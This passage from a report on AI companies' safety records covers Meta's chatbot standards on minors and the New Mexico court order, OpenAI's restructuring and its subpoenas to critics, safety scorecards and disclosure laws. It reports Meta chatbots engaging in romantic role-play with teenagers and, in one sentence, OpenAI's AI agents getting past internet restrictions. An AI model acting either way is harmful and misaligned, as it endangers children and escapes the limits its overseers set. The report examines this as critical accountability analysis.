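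Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, confirmed that the document was genuine. He said the passages about children were "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies", and that Meta had removed them. It did so only after Reuters asked about them that month. He said Meta's policies already prohibited sexualised role-play between adults and minors, but acknowledged that the company had enforced them inconsistently. Meta had not revised the other passages Reuters raised, and declined to release the new version.

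The passages included a limit that changed at age 13, so whoever wrote them had thought about what a chatbot could say to a child and decided where it should stop. Three departments then approved the document. "Erroneous" could mean that busy reviewers approved a very long document without reading every example, but that would not explain how the passages came to be written. Meta's staff and contractors were using the document to judge chatbots' answers, so it was the policy in practice, whatever a stricter policy elsewhere may have said.

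Stone's point about enforcement doesn't fit well with this either. Inconsistent enforcement normally means that staff failed to apply a good rule, but a contractor who approved a flirtatious reply to a 14-year-old would have been following the written standards.

Meta could also have found the mistake earlier. It had known since at least February that reporters were investigating sexual role-play, and in April it built a version of Meta AI for teenagers. Someone working on that version should have checked the standards' rules on minors, but either nobody did or someone read the passages and left them in.

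Meta kept the revised standards private, so outsiders could not check its claim that it had removed the passages. On this report's scale, the removal counts as a statement, although Reuters' questions clearly prompted it.

### What Meta's executives had discussed

More evidence about the "error" came from a lawsuit that New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, brought against Meta in December 2023. On 26 January 2026 the court released internal messages that the state had obtained from the company. *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026), a Reuters report published by DZRH News, described the messages.

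In January 2024 Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, wrote that he did not think letting adults create romantic AI characters who were under 18 was "advisable or defensible". Antigone Davis, the global safety head, agreed that staff should push to block it. Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global policy, feared that sexual conversations could become teenagers' main use of the AI companions. He asked whether Meta wanted its products to be known for that, "never mind the inevitable societal backlash".

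According to one of the messages, from February 2024, Zuckerberg thought that companions should not have explicit conversations with younger teenagers, at least, and that adults should not have romances with AI characters under 18. But a meeting summary from the same month recorded that he wanted Meta to be "less restrictive than proposed" and to emphasise choice. In March, an employee wrote that staff had "pushed hard" for controls that would let parents turn the chatbots off, but that managers had refused, citing Zuckerberg's decision.

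Stone accused the state of "cherry-picking". He said even these documents showed Zuckerberg directing that explicit AIs not be available to younger users and that adults not be able to create under-18 romantic characters. Stone was right that the record is not wholly against Zuckerberg, but it is also second-hand, since the documents the state cited include no messages Zuckerberg wrote.

But Stone's defence makes the word "erroneous" harder to accept. If Zuckerberg wanted to block explicit conversations with younger teenagers, that could still permit romantic ones, and in March 2024 employees wrote about romance chatbots that under-18s would be allowed to use. The leaked standards made a similar distinction between explicit and romantic conversations. Meta also did not fully carry out the other instruction Stone attributed to Zuckerberg. More than a year later, The Wall Street Journal found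 that adults could still have romantic role-play with characters who described themselves as high-school age.

Jeff Horwitz wrote both the newspaper's investigation and Reuters' reports, so their accounts of Zuckerberg's views are not fully independent. The court documents matter partly because they support his anonymous sources' claim that safety staff had objected and senior managers had overruled some of their proposals.

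### New training, parental controls and a pause

| Change | When | Most likely cause | What outsiders could confirm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots trained to avoid romance, suicide, self-harm and eating disorders with teenagers | Late August 2025 | The Reuters report and the political reaction | Answers in the product, but not the rules behind them |
| Parental controls for AI characters and reports on chat topics | Announced 17 October 2025; topic reports from April 2026 | Press criticism and lawsuits | Topic reports in parents' accounts |
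| Pause on teenagers' access to AI characters | Announced 23 January 2026 | Approaching trials | Whether teenagers could still open the characters |
| Ban on romantic or sexualised chats with under-18s in New Mexico | 6 August 2026 | Court order | Reports to the court twice a year |

Senator Josh Hawley, who had questioned Meta about the LLaMA leak in 2023, opened an investigation the day after the Reuters report and demanded the company's documents, according to *'Kids Deserve Protection'* (2025), from his office. About two weeks later, Meta said it was retraining its chatbots to refuse romantic conversations with teenagers, which closed the gap left in April. It also restricted teenagers to characters for education and creativity.

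Meta spokesperson Stephanie Otway called these "interim changes" and admitted that the previous guidelines had been inadequate, according to The Decoder's *Meta updates its chatbots to block sensitive and romantic conversations with teens* (2025). This was a better answer than Stone's because it accepted that the rules themselves were at fault.

In October, two and a half weeks after OpenAI introduced its parental controls, Meta announced its own. Mosseri and Wang (2025), in *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens*, wrote that parents could switch off one-on-one chats with AI characters, block particular characters and see which topics their teenagers discussed. They promised to start introducing these controls early in 2026. Fortune (2025) noted that the plan would not let parents see full conversations or switch off Meta AI itself.

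That week Meta also announced that teenagers on Instagram would see PG-13 content by default, and it applied a similar standard to its chatbots. The label came from American film ratings and suggested an outside standard, but Meta itself decided what met it. In April 2026, after reaching an agreement with the Motion Picture Association, Meta stated in a note added to its post that the association was not rating or endorsing its settings.

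Before the parental controls for AI characters arrived, Meta announced that it would suspend teenagers' access to the characters worldwide. The suspension covered people who had given a teenage birthday and those Meta suspected were teenagers based on its age prediction software. Teenagers could still use Meta AI. Meta said it was building a better version of the characters and wanted the parental controls to apply to the new version.

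This may be true, but litigation better explains the timing. Meta announced the pause the week before it was due to stand trial in Los Angeles over harm to children, as The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Meta pauses teen access to AI characters* (2026) pointed out. The New Mexico trial was to start ten days after the announcement, and Meta's lawyers had tried to keep testimony about chatbots out of it, according to Engadget's *Meta is temporarily pulling teens' access from its AI chatbot characters* (2026). The US Federal Trade Commission and the Texas attorney general were also investigating Meta and other companies. Meta also knew what was in the internal messages that became public three days after the announcement.

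Parents got the topic reports in April, six months after the announcement. Meta's *Helping Parents Understand the Conversations Their Teens Are Having With AI* (2026) explains that a supervising parent can see the subjects a teenager has raised in the past seven days, such as school or health, and categories within them, such as mental health. This partly protects a teenager with a good reason for privacy, such as one asking about abuse at home. But a parent who sees "mental health" can't tell whether the teenager was writing an essay or in distress, and none of the topics Meta named would obviously reveal a romantic conversation.

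In July, Meta began alerting parents to conversations about suicide and self-harm after review by its staff. Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress* (2026) also stated that the company trains Meta AI not to hold romantic or sexual conversations with teenagers. Hutchinson's *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app* (2026) reported that in October Meta extended parental supervision to the separate Meta AI app, where parents again see topics but not conversations. MediaPost's *Meta Expands AI Parental Supervision Tools Amid Mounting Safety Concerns* (2026) reported that parents around the world would also be able to restrict their teenagers' use of the app. The topic reports are confirmed and have remained in place, and they reverse the decision employees attributed to Zuckerberg in 2024.

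It is harder to tell whether the retraining worked. In May 2026 Brian Levine, an expert on online child exploitation, testified in New Mexico about how adults and adolescents could misuse Meta's chatbots for sexualised conversations. The judge accepted this evidence but did not specify in his brief summary whether it concerned the chatbots before or after the retraining.

### The New Mexico order

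The New Mexico case was mostly about Facebook and Instagram. A jury found 75,000 violations of consumer protection law, and a judge then ruled that the platforms were a public nuisance. Meta was ordered to pay $942 million in total, according to the New Mexico Department of Justice's *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026).

Three paragraphs of New Mexico's First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) deal with chatbots. In them, the judge responded to Meta's complaint about manufactured tests. He noted that Meta had spent much of the trial explaining how often teenagers get round its safety tools, yet expressed "exasperated surprise" that they did not use its chatbots as intended. He found it reasonable to expect people to misuse the chatbots.

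He ordered Meta to prevent users under 18 in New Mexico from having romantic or sexualised conversations with its chatbots. Meta must also stop adults there from simulating such conversations with someone under 18, a problem that its safety staff had raised in January 2024. Before the order, Meta could relax its rules without telling anyone. It now needs the state's written agreement or the court's permission to weaken the minimum protections in New Mexico.

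The judge exempted WhatsApp, where people can also use Meta AI, from the order because he found that it had not contributed to the nuisance. The restrictions last five years, and an appeal could suspend them if Meta posts a bond.

Later in August, Meta agreed to pay about $18 billion in a settlement with 52 attorneys general from US states and territories. Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) lists protections including daily time limits and better detection of teenagers who register as adults, but no specific rule about chatbots. Better age detection should still help, because the chatbot restrictions work only if Meta knows which users are teenagers. In New Mexico, Meta must file its first public compliance report by 31 December 2026, unless an appeal changes this.

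## 2025: OpenAI's restructuring and its dispute with nonprofit critics

Delaware and California got binding safety promises from OpenAI in October 2025 without suing, because OpenAI wanted to change its corporate structure and the two states' attorneys general could have tried to block the change. New Mexico, by contrast, had to sue Meta and win before it could bind the company to rules about children. By October 2025, OpenAI was also demanding documents from several of the small nonprofits that had campaigned against its restructuring.

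### Why critics saw a safety issue

In 2019, OpenAI set up a for-profit business under its nonprofit board. The directors had a legal duty to the nonprofit's mission, that AGI should benefit all of humanity, even if investors lost money. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* (2025) explained that the attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it holds its assets, could enforce that duty on the public's behalf.

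Suppose a new model would earn billions, but the directors thought it had a small chance of causing a disaster. Under the 2019 structure, the directors could hold the model back without considering profit. The directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation have to weigh its public purpose against shareholders' interests, and only shareholders can sue them for getting the balance wrong.

OpenAI also capped investors' profits, and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. The cap reduced how much investors could gain from a reckless race to build AGI. In its charter, a statement of principles, OpenAI promised that if a safety-conscious project with compatible values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and help it.

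When Altman testified to Congress in May 2023, he listed nonprofit control and the profit cap among OpenAI's safeguards. Critics asked why he saw them as obstacles a year later.

The nonprofit had less control in practice than it had legally. Its board clearly used that control against management only once, when it dismissed Altman in November 2023, and he returned within days. But if the directors neglected their legal duty, the attorneys general could still enforce it.

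### The plan and the reversal

On 27 December 2024 OpenAI (2024) announced a plan to turn its business into a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares. The corporation would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business", while the nonprofit would own some of its shares and do charitable work in fields such as health care and education. OpenAI said it needed more capital than it had imagined, and that investors at this scale wanted conventional equity. It also objected that the existing structure did not let the board directly consider the interests of the people financing the mission, a restriction that critics saw as the purpose of the structure.

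OpenAI had raised more than $130 million in donations as a charity, and its plan to restructure as a public benefit corporation meant giving up a protection it already had. It could fairly point out that Anthropic was already a public benefit corporation. Miles Brundage, who had left OpenAI that October, saw "red flags" in the plan. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives* (2024), he worried that a well-funded nonprofit would leave the business free to become a "normal company".

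Two groups appealed to the attorneys general in April 2025. A coalition of nonprofits, foundations and labour leaders sent California the *Petition to Attorney General re OpenAI* (2025), dated 9 April, which asked the state to take OpenAI to court and move its charitable assets to independent nonprofits. The Not For Private Gain letter, dated 17 April and published on 23 April, asked both states to stop the restructuring and keep the nonprofit in control. Goldman (2025), in *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG*, counted more than 30 signatories to this letter, including nine former OpenAI employees.

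On 5 May OpenAI (2025) announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. The company kept much of the rest of the plan, including the public benefit corporation and ordinary shares with no profit cap. Altman wrote that the cap had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AGI, but not "in a world of many great AGI companies". This argument is reasonable with regard to money, since competition should limit any one company's profits, but poor with regard to safety, because the charter had treated a race between developers as a danger.

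The letter's organisers answered that the new plan "might be a step in the right direction" but that OpenAI had to provide more detail (Not For Private Gain, 2025).

### What became binding

OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit is now called the OpenAI Foundation, and the business is OpenAI Group. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, said that day that she did not object, on conditions that OpenAI had accepted. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had reached a similar agreement with the company a day earlier.

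The table below draws mainly on a comparison in Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025).

| | 2019 structure | December 2024 plan | October 2025 outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls the business | The nonprofit's board | The new corporation | The Foundation appoints the directors and can veto safety decisions |
| What directors must put first | The mission | Nothing; they balance it with other interests | The mission alone on safety and security; otherwise a balance |
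| Promise to stop and help a careful rival | Yes | Not mentioned | Yes, but not in the corporation's founding certificate |
| Who governs AGI | The nonprofit | Not mentioned | No special right for the Foundation |
| Profits above the cap | Go to the nonprofit | Cap not mentioned | No cap; the Foundation owns 26% and may receive more |

The most important terms for safety concern the Safety and Security Committee, which OpenAI created in May 2024 and Zico Kolter chairs. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) keeps it as a committee of the Foundation and requires a contract giving it "an effective approval right" over the business's safety and security actions. The committee can demand safeguards or halt a release even if OpenAI's tests put the model below the company's own risk thresholds, such as "High" under the Preparedness Framework.

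Kolter cannot sit on the business's board, but he can attend its meetings and see the information its directors receive. OpenAI must notify the attorney general before materially changing the committee's authority.

Most of these powers already existed. Under the agreement, which refers to a September 2024 board resolution, the committee "has and will continue to have" the authority to halt releases. But before October 2025, OpenAI's directors could have abolished the committee on their own. The agreement can end only if both sides consent in writing, and a San Francisco court would settle any dispute. On the scale used here, this is a change that outsiders can confirm and is stronger than a company policy.

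OpenAI also agreed to meet regularly with California's officials, to report publicly at least once a year on progress towards its mission, and to give 21 days' notice before certain changes to the Foundation's control. One clause commits OpenAI to "continue to undertake measures" to reduce risks to teenagers. The clause sets no standard for those measures, so almost any parental control would satisfy it.

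### What critics say OpenAI still gave up

Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because the nonprofit had never imposed its values on the business (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). His claim overlooks the board's dismissal of Altman in 2023, though Altman's reinstatement days later somewhat supports it. Experts and advocates also told CalMatters (*OpenAI just cut a deal with California*, 2025) that the business could still end up making the decisions.

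Nearly the same people run both organisations. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, every Foundation director except Kolter also joined the business's board, including the three who had served with him on the safety committee since 2024. They must ignore shareholders' interests on safety questions but consider them on most others. Directors may struggle to do both, especially when a safety decision would cost the company a lot. A second director was due to leave the business's board by late October 2026, and OpenAI's page still described this as a future step in June 2026.

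Other shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If votes follow ownership, these shareholders would need about nine-tenths of the shares that the Foundation does not own. That would be difficult, but Microsoft alone held about 27% of the company.

The loss of the profit caps is harder to value because OpenAI has not published their details. In a hypothetical example, the caps let investors share in the first $1 trillion of OpenAI's value, and the nonprofit owns 2% of that and everything above it. If OpenAI were worth $500 billion, the nonprofit would have $10 billion under the old terms and $130 billion under the new ones. If OpenAI were worth $10 trillion, it would have about $9 trillion under the old terms and $2.6 trillion under the new ones, plus whatever its right to extra shares brought. The Foundation does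 better under the new terms unless OpenAI becomes extraordinarily valuable, which is the outcome the caps were meant to address.

That right to extra shares takes effect only if OpenAI's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. The Foundation's own committee decides whether to delay a model, and critics fear that the share-price condition gives the Foundation a reason to favour speed. They also regret that the duty to put the mission first does not cover lobbying, but they judged the outcome a "substantial improvement" on the December plan.

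### The letter or the attorneys general

In May, OpenAI said it had decided to keep the nonprofit in control after "hearing from civic leaders" and holding talks with the two attorneys general. In October, Bret Taylor wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* (2025) that OpenAI had made several changes as a result of its discussions with the attorneys general. He did not mention civic leaders as a cause.

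The letter may not have caused the reversal, although it was published only 12 days earlier. Jennings had opened her review in October 2024, more than six months before the letter. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) attributes the reversal to "engagement and prompting" by her and Bonta. Officials, like the signatories, have an interest in claiming credit, but only the officials could have gone to court.

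OpenAI also had its own reason to keep the nonprofit in charge. The Financial Times reported in February 2025, two months before the letter, that the company was considering giving the nonprofit special voting rights to defend against a hostile takeover by Musk.

OpenAI publicly thanked civic leaders but conceded little in response to their formal complaint. Ten days after the reversal, it told Bonta in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that the April petition contained "serious misconceptions". According to *What OpenAI told California's Attorney General*, the company also acknowledged in the response that the nonprofit's oversight had put off investors.

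The attorneys general probably had the most influence on the restructuring. The letter's influence is easier to see in the specific terms. The safeguards it listed as at risk included a majority-independent board and the charter's promise to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious project that was close to building AGI first. Both states secured versions of these two safeguards, and a lawyer in Jennings's office later called the charter one of the main concessions. The officials had the critics' list to work from, but their own lawyers and financial advisers might have asked for the same terms without it.

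### Subpoenas to the critics

While the attorneys general were still negotiating, OpenAI began sending subpoenas, legal demands for documents, to groups that had opposed the restructuring. At least seven nonprofits received them, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). OpenAI issued them in its defence against Musk's lawsuit to stop the restructuring, and suggested that the groups had links to him.

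One recipient was the Midas Project, the watchdog that had noticed xAI's missed deadline. On 19 August, Tyler Johnston, its founder and only employee, learned that a man was at his door in Oklahoma with legal papers. OpenAI wanted to know who had funded the group, how much each donor had given and when, and it wanted every document about OpenAI's governance and any change to it. In *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025), Johnston said that he did not mind being asked about Musk, but that public filings showed the group had taken in less than $75,000 the previous year.

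The Midas Project had also worked with the Tech Oversight Project on *The OpenAI Files*, a 50-page report on OpenAI's change from a little-known nonprofit into a large business. One part deals with conflicts of interest among the chief executive and directors, and the critics later cited it when they questioned whether some of the directors OpenAI called independent really were. OpenAI does not seem to have published a detailed answer. The report drew on confidential conversations with former employees, so full compliance with the subpoena would have shown OpenAI who had talked.

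Encode, a policy group with three full-time staff, had supported SB 53, the California law on frontier AI. A sheriff's deputy served Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, at home as he and his wife sat down to dinner. Calvin waited until the governor had signed the law, then wrote on 10 October that OpenAI had used the Musk case as a pretext to intimidate critics. *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law* (Goldman, 2025) reports Calvin's account that Encode had refused to hand over any documents, that Musk did not fund it, and that OpenAI had not replied.

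Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, defended the company the same day. He wrote that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk without fully disclosing its funding, and that OpenAI wanted to know whether competitors were behind it. He called subpoenas a routine step in litigation and said the process server had phoned Calvin beforehand to arrange a time. He also published the requests to Encode, which Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #15* reprints with hostile commentary.

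The nine requests only partly support Kwon's account. Six mention Musk by name, and another concerns a bid to buy OpenAI in February 2025. The other two ask for all of Encode's funding sources and all its documents about OpenAI's governance, whether or not they involve Musk. One of the six that name Musk asks for everything concerning SB 53, "including" any coordination with him, so it would also cover Encode's private messages with legislators about the bill. Kwon replied that "all" is standard wording, which lawyers on each side then narrow through negotiation. That is often true, but Encode, which had three employees, needed a lawyer to negotiate and found one who worked for free.

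Kwon also wrote that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53 and had only suggested ways to harmonise it with other rules. In its letter to the governor, the company had asked California to treat developers as compliant if they had signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or joined the European Union's code of practice. Calvin thought this could have exempted OpenAI from the law's main requirements.

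OpenAI had some reason for its suspicion, since Musk was suing the company, ran a competitor, and had signed the pause letter from the Future of Life Institute, which was also subpoenaed. The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions* reported an OpenAI lawyer's explanation that the subpoenas were meant to expose conflicts of interest. But the San Francisco Foundation, which also received one, said it had told OpenAI months earlier that it had no relationship with Musk. Michael Page, a former OpenAI employee who had worked with several of the groups, pointed out that the Midas Project and at least two others had filed nothing in Musk's case.

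In August a judge said the court was reconsidering its decision to allow this line of inquiry, "having seen the scope" of what OpenAI was seeking. Whatever OpenAI intended, the subpoenas caused problems for the people who received them. Johnston tried to buy legal insurance afterwards and every insurer turned him down, at least one of them because of the dispute.

Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, also criticized the company. Writing in a personal capacity, he said that "this doesn't seem great" and that speaking up might put his career at risk. He agreed that Musk was "out to get us", but warned against becoming "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one". He recalled the 2024 dispute over nondisparagement agreements, in which OpenAI admitted a mistake and corrected it. This time OpenAI responded only with statements from Kwon, who defended its conduct twice and conceded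 nothing.

OpenAI continued to treat Musk as the main issue. In April 2026 Kwon asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to investigate Musk's efforts to block the restructuring, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware* (2026). Musk lost his lawsuit on 18 May. Michigan Public (2026) reported that an advisory jury found he had sued too late and the judge agreed, so the court never decided whether OpenAI's leaders had breached a charitable trust.

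### Anthropic's answer to David Sacks

In the same month as Calvin's complaint, David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, wrote that Anthropic was spreading fear to win regulation that would suit it and harm startups. Like Kwon, Sacks questioned his opponents' motives, but he complained that Anthropic talked about safety too much.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published a reply on 21 October. He stressed how much the company agreed with the administration, mentioned its work for the Defense Department and said it would prefer a national standard to separate state laws. He did not withdraw Anthropic's support for SB 53. He answered the charge about startups by noting that they were important Anthropic customers and that the law exempted companies with annual revenue below $500 million.

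The revenue threshold was Amodei's best point, because anyone could check it in the law and it put the main burden on Anthropic and its largest competitors. It does not fully answer the accusation, since a company known for caution may still benefit when the law requires everyone to be cautious. Amodei's reply was also only a statement, but Sacks had not asked for any safety improvement that Anthropic could have made. Anthropic kept its position under pressure from a government that was also its customer, and it did not demand its critic's correspondence.

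OpenAI later moved closer to that position. In August 2026, after hacking incidents involving its models, it asked California to add rules to SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

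## Independent scorecards and disclosure laws

For most of 2023 to 2025, American critics had no law like SB 53 to hold the five companies to, so researchers and campaigners made scorecards from the companies' voluntary promises and published documents. California, New York and the European Union have since turned some of those promises into legal duties.

### Four scorecards

In the White House study by Wang and colleagues, two of the authors separately scored each signatory on all 30 indicators. They agreed on about three-quarters of the scores, and all four authors settled the rest together. They scored the companies only once, so the study can't show whether any of them improved.

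The Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter in 2023, has graded companies four times. Outside reviewers give each company a letter grade in up to six areas, such as risk assessment and governance, and the institute averages the grades on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+). The first edition, *AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), had seven reviewers and 42 indicators, according to Tom's Guide's *Meta gets an F in first AI safety scorecard*. The December 2025 edition, *AI Safety Index* (2025), had eight reviewers and 35 indicators. The latest edition, *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, had seven reviewers and 37 indicators.

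A team from Stanford and other universities produces the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies on 100 indicators of how much they disclose. Many of the indicators cover topics that have little to do with safety, such as the source of the training data and the energy used in training. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the third edition.

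| | White House study (end of 2024) | Safety index, December 2024 | Safety index, December 2025 | Safety index, July 2026 | Transparency index, 2023 / 2024 / 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | C (2.13) | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) | 36 / 51 / 46 |
| OpenAI | 83% | D+ (1.32) | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) | 48 / 49 / 35 |
| Google | 77% | D+ (1.55) | C (2.08) | C (2.01) | 40 / 47 / 41 |
| Meta | 67% | F (0.65) | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) | 54 / 60 / 31 |
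| xAI | Did not sign | D- (0.75) | D (1.17) | F (0.65) | – / – / 14 |

The safety index suggests that all five companies improved in 2025 and that only Meta clearly improved in the first half of 2026. OpenAI fell from C+ to C, but by only 0.03 points, which is too small to mean much, and the July report gives the grade as C+ in one place. xAI fell much further, and the reviewers criticised it for sexualised images of real people, including children, and for "gaping holes" in its tests for dangerous abilities.

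The transparency scores fell sharply in 2025, but the team had also rewritten many of the indicators, so some of the fall may be because the new ones are harder to meet. Meta lost 29 points, far more than the other three companies the team had scored before. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) links the changes in score to real changes in practice, noting that Meta published no technical report for Llama 4 and that Google released its Gemini 2.5 documents late.

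The Midas Project published its tracker of the Seoul commitments on 10 February 2025, the day safety frameworks were due. Of the sixteen original signatories, Anthropic received the highest grade, a B-, and six received an F (The Midas Project, 2025). The Midas Project found that ten signatories, including Meta and xAI, had not fully met the commitments. METR lists both companies as having published frameworks, so the two organisations disagree about how much a framework must contain to count. The tracker's maker advised readers not to take the grades too seriously and called them one opinionated take.

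### What the grades miss

Most of these scores measure what a company has disclosed. Wang and colleagues deliberately excluded leaks, journalism and outside analysis. This is fair in one respect, because it lets a company control its own score, but it also means that Vox's reporting on OpenAI's exit agreements and *The Washington Post*'s on the rushed tests of GPT-4o could not count against the company. OpenAI came first in the study, which uses evidence up to the end of 2024, the year the company closed two safety teams. It failed only five indicators, including the one for empowering its trust and safety staff.

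Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations. The researchers gave credit for constructive steps even if a company also did something contradictory, and they mention that encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. In the year their evidence covers, Meta's managers refused to let parents turn off its chatbots, according to messages released later, so no outsider could have taken the refusal into account at the time.

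A company can also score points for measures it hasn't taken. Four of the 30 indicators concern watermarks and similar labels for AI-generated audio and images, and companies that made no such models generally got full marks. Anthropic got all four. Excluding these indicators would lower its score only from 80% to 77%, but the drop could be large for a company with a lower score.

The reviewers for the safety index also use journalism and lawsuits, so their grades come closer to measuring conduct. But they can weigh the evidence within each area as they like, so the grades are hard to trace to particular facts. In February 2026 Anthropic gave up its promise to pause if it could not make a dangerous model safe. One reviewer wrote that this had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", yet Anthropic's grade for its safety framework rose from C+ to B- between the two latest editions.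 A reader who saw only the grade could think Anthropic had strengthened its commitments. Reviewers liked the framework's detail and its provision for outside review, and may have thought these outweighed the lost promise. The panel had also changed, with two reviewers leaving and one joining.

The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't verify what companies tell it and has to assume their official reports are true. It also can't judge how well they protect model weights, because they rarely publish enough about it. The July edition, which used evidence collected up to 3 June, ranked OpenAI narrowly first for risk assessment. According to Casar (2026), a letter from a member of Congress to Altman, AI agents at OpenAI had first got past the company's internet restrictions on 26 May. The reviewers could not have known this. They did notice the related weakness that OpenAI had finished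 some outside testing only after its own staff were already using the model widely.

### Who does the grading

The companies could reasonably object to the graders. The Future of Life Institute campaigns against the development of superintelligence, and its indicators include whether a company has endorsed a statement calling for a prohibition and whether it answered the institute's own survey. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) noted that several reviewers are prominent researchers and advocates with serious worries about advanced AI. The institute says it chose reviewers without conflicts of interest, but one of them, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, which OpenAI had subpoenaed in 2025. OpenAI had also subpoenaed the institute. There is no sign that this lowered OpenAI's score, but outsiders can't check because the institute keeps individual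 grades confidential.

Google DeepMind said of the first edition that its approach to safety went beyond what the index captured. That is probably true of every company on the list, and the institute accepts that its index may undervalue things like safety culture. The French developer Mistral, which came last in July 2026, argued to Axios that the index penalises open models, which outsiders can inspect and users can fit with whatever controls they need.

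Meta could have made the same complaint. The transparency index has an indicator for releasing a model's weights, but in December 2025 the Future of Life Institute advised Meta to be more cautious about releasing them. This difference partly explains why Meta received the top transparency score in 2023 and an F for safety a year later. Still, releasing weights does not excuse Meta from describing its tests, and Stanford HAI found that Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba disclosed little despite releasing theirs.

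Some evidence suggests that companies respond to the grades, mostly when doing so takes little effort. In December 2025 the institute advised Meta to complete its survey, and Meta did so for the next edition. xAI, which had answered before, stopped answering. Anthropic had promised to publish its whistleblowing policy and had done so by June 2026. The institute also asked Anthropic for measurable thresholds in December and had to ask again in July. Wan and colleagues suspect that the big developers want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but see little benefit in a high one. That would explain why Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Meta all finished in the middle of the transparency index.

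### From promises to duties

A bad grade has no legal consequences, but breaking a disclosure law can lead to a fine. As background, the Future of Life Institute now gives its reviewers the relevant parts of SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, an Illinois law called SB 315 and the European code of practice. The table below compares the rules for the largest developers in the three places where the duties are best established.

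| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | European Union: AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it applies | From 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | Duties from August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
| Safety framework | Publish one and follow it; publish and justify any important change within 30 days | Publish one and follow it | Under the code, write one, follow it and give it to the EU's AI Office |
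| Safety report | Public, no later than the model's release | Public, no later than the model's release | Under the code, to the AI Office, normally by release; a public summary where needed |
| Serious incidents | Tell the state within 15 days, or an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | Tell the state within 72 hours | Under the code, a first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
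| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main requirements apply to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. The law closes the biggest gap in the White House commitments, which set no deadline for safety reports. A large developer must now publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessment by the day it releases a new frontier model. The developer must also disclose how much outside evaluators were involved, which Google was slow to do for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

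Google might still have had a defence under the new law. Under SB 53, making a model available mainly to develop or evaluate it is not deployment, and Google had called its March 2025 release "experimental". But a court would probably find it hard to accept that hundreds of millions of free users were mainly evaluating a model.

The law also gives legal force to the Seoul promise to explain changes to a safety framework in public. Companies can still set their own thresholds and loosen a rule before it applies. Anthropic could lawfully have dropped its promise to pause, provided it published the change and its reasons, as it did. The law mainly punishes companies for breaking or misdescribing their current rules, which gives their lawyers a reason to prefer vague ones. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* found vagueness in these documents and noted that they matter more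 as legislation comes to rely on them, which also makes their vagueness more important.

SB 53 protects staff whose work involves assessing or managing critical safety risks. Other employees who notice a danger have to rely on older whistleblower laws. A company can't forbid the protected staff to report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the state attorney general, federal authorities or suitable people inside the company, or punish them for doing so. Large developers must also offer them an anonymous reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates. The law meets much of the second principle in the Right to Warn letter, but not the fourth, because it doesn't protect staff who tell journalists.

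The law's definition of catastrophe also leaves out most of the complaints from 2025. It requires a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A chatbot that encourages one teenager's suicide, or flirts with a child, falls well short of that threshold, so families and attorneys general have had to use other laws against OpenAI and Meta.

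New York's legislators passed a stricter RAISE Act in 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that they would bring it closer to California's law. The main remaining differences are New York's shorter deadline for reporting incidents, its higher fine for repeat violations and its new state office to oversee developers.

### The European code

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks, secure them and report serious incidents. The code of practice, published in July 2025, explains in detail how to do this. Companies may refuse to sign it, but must then show the European Commission that they comply with the Act in another way.

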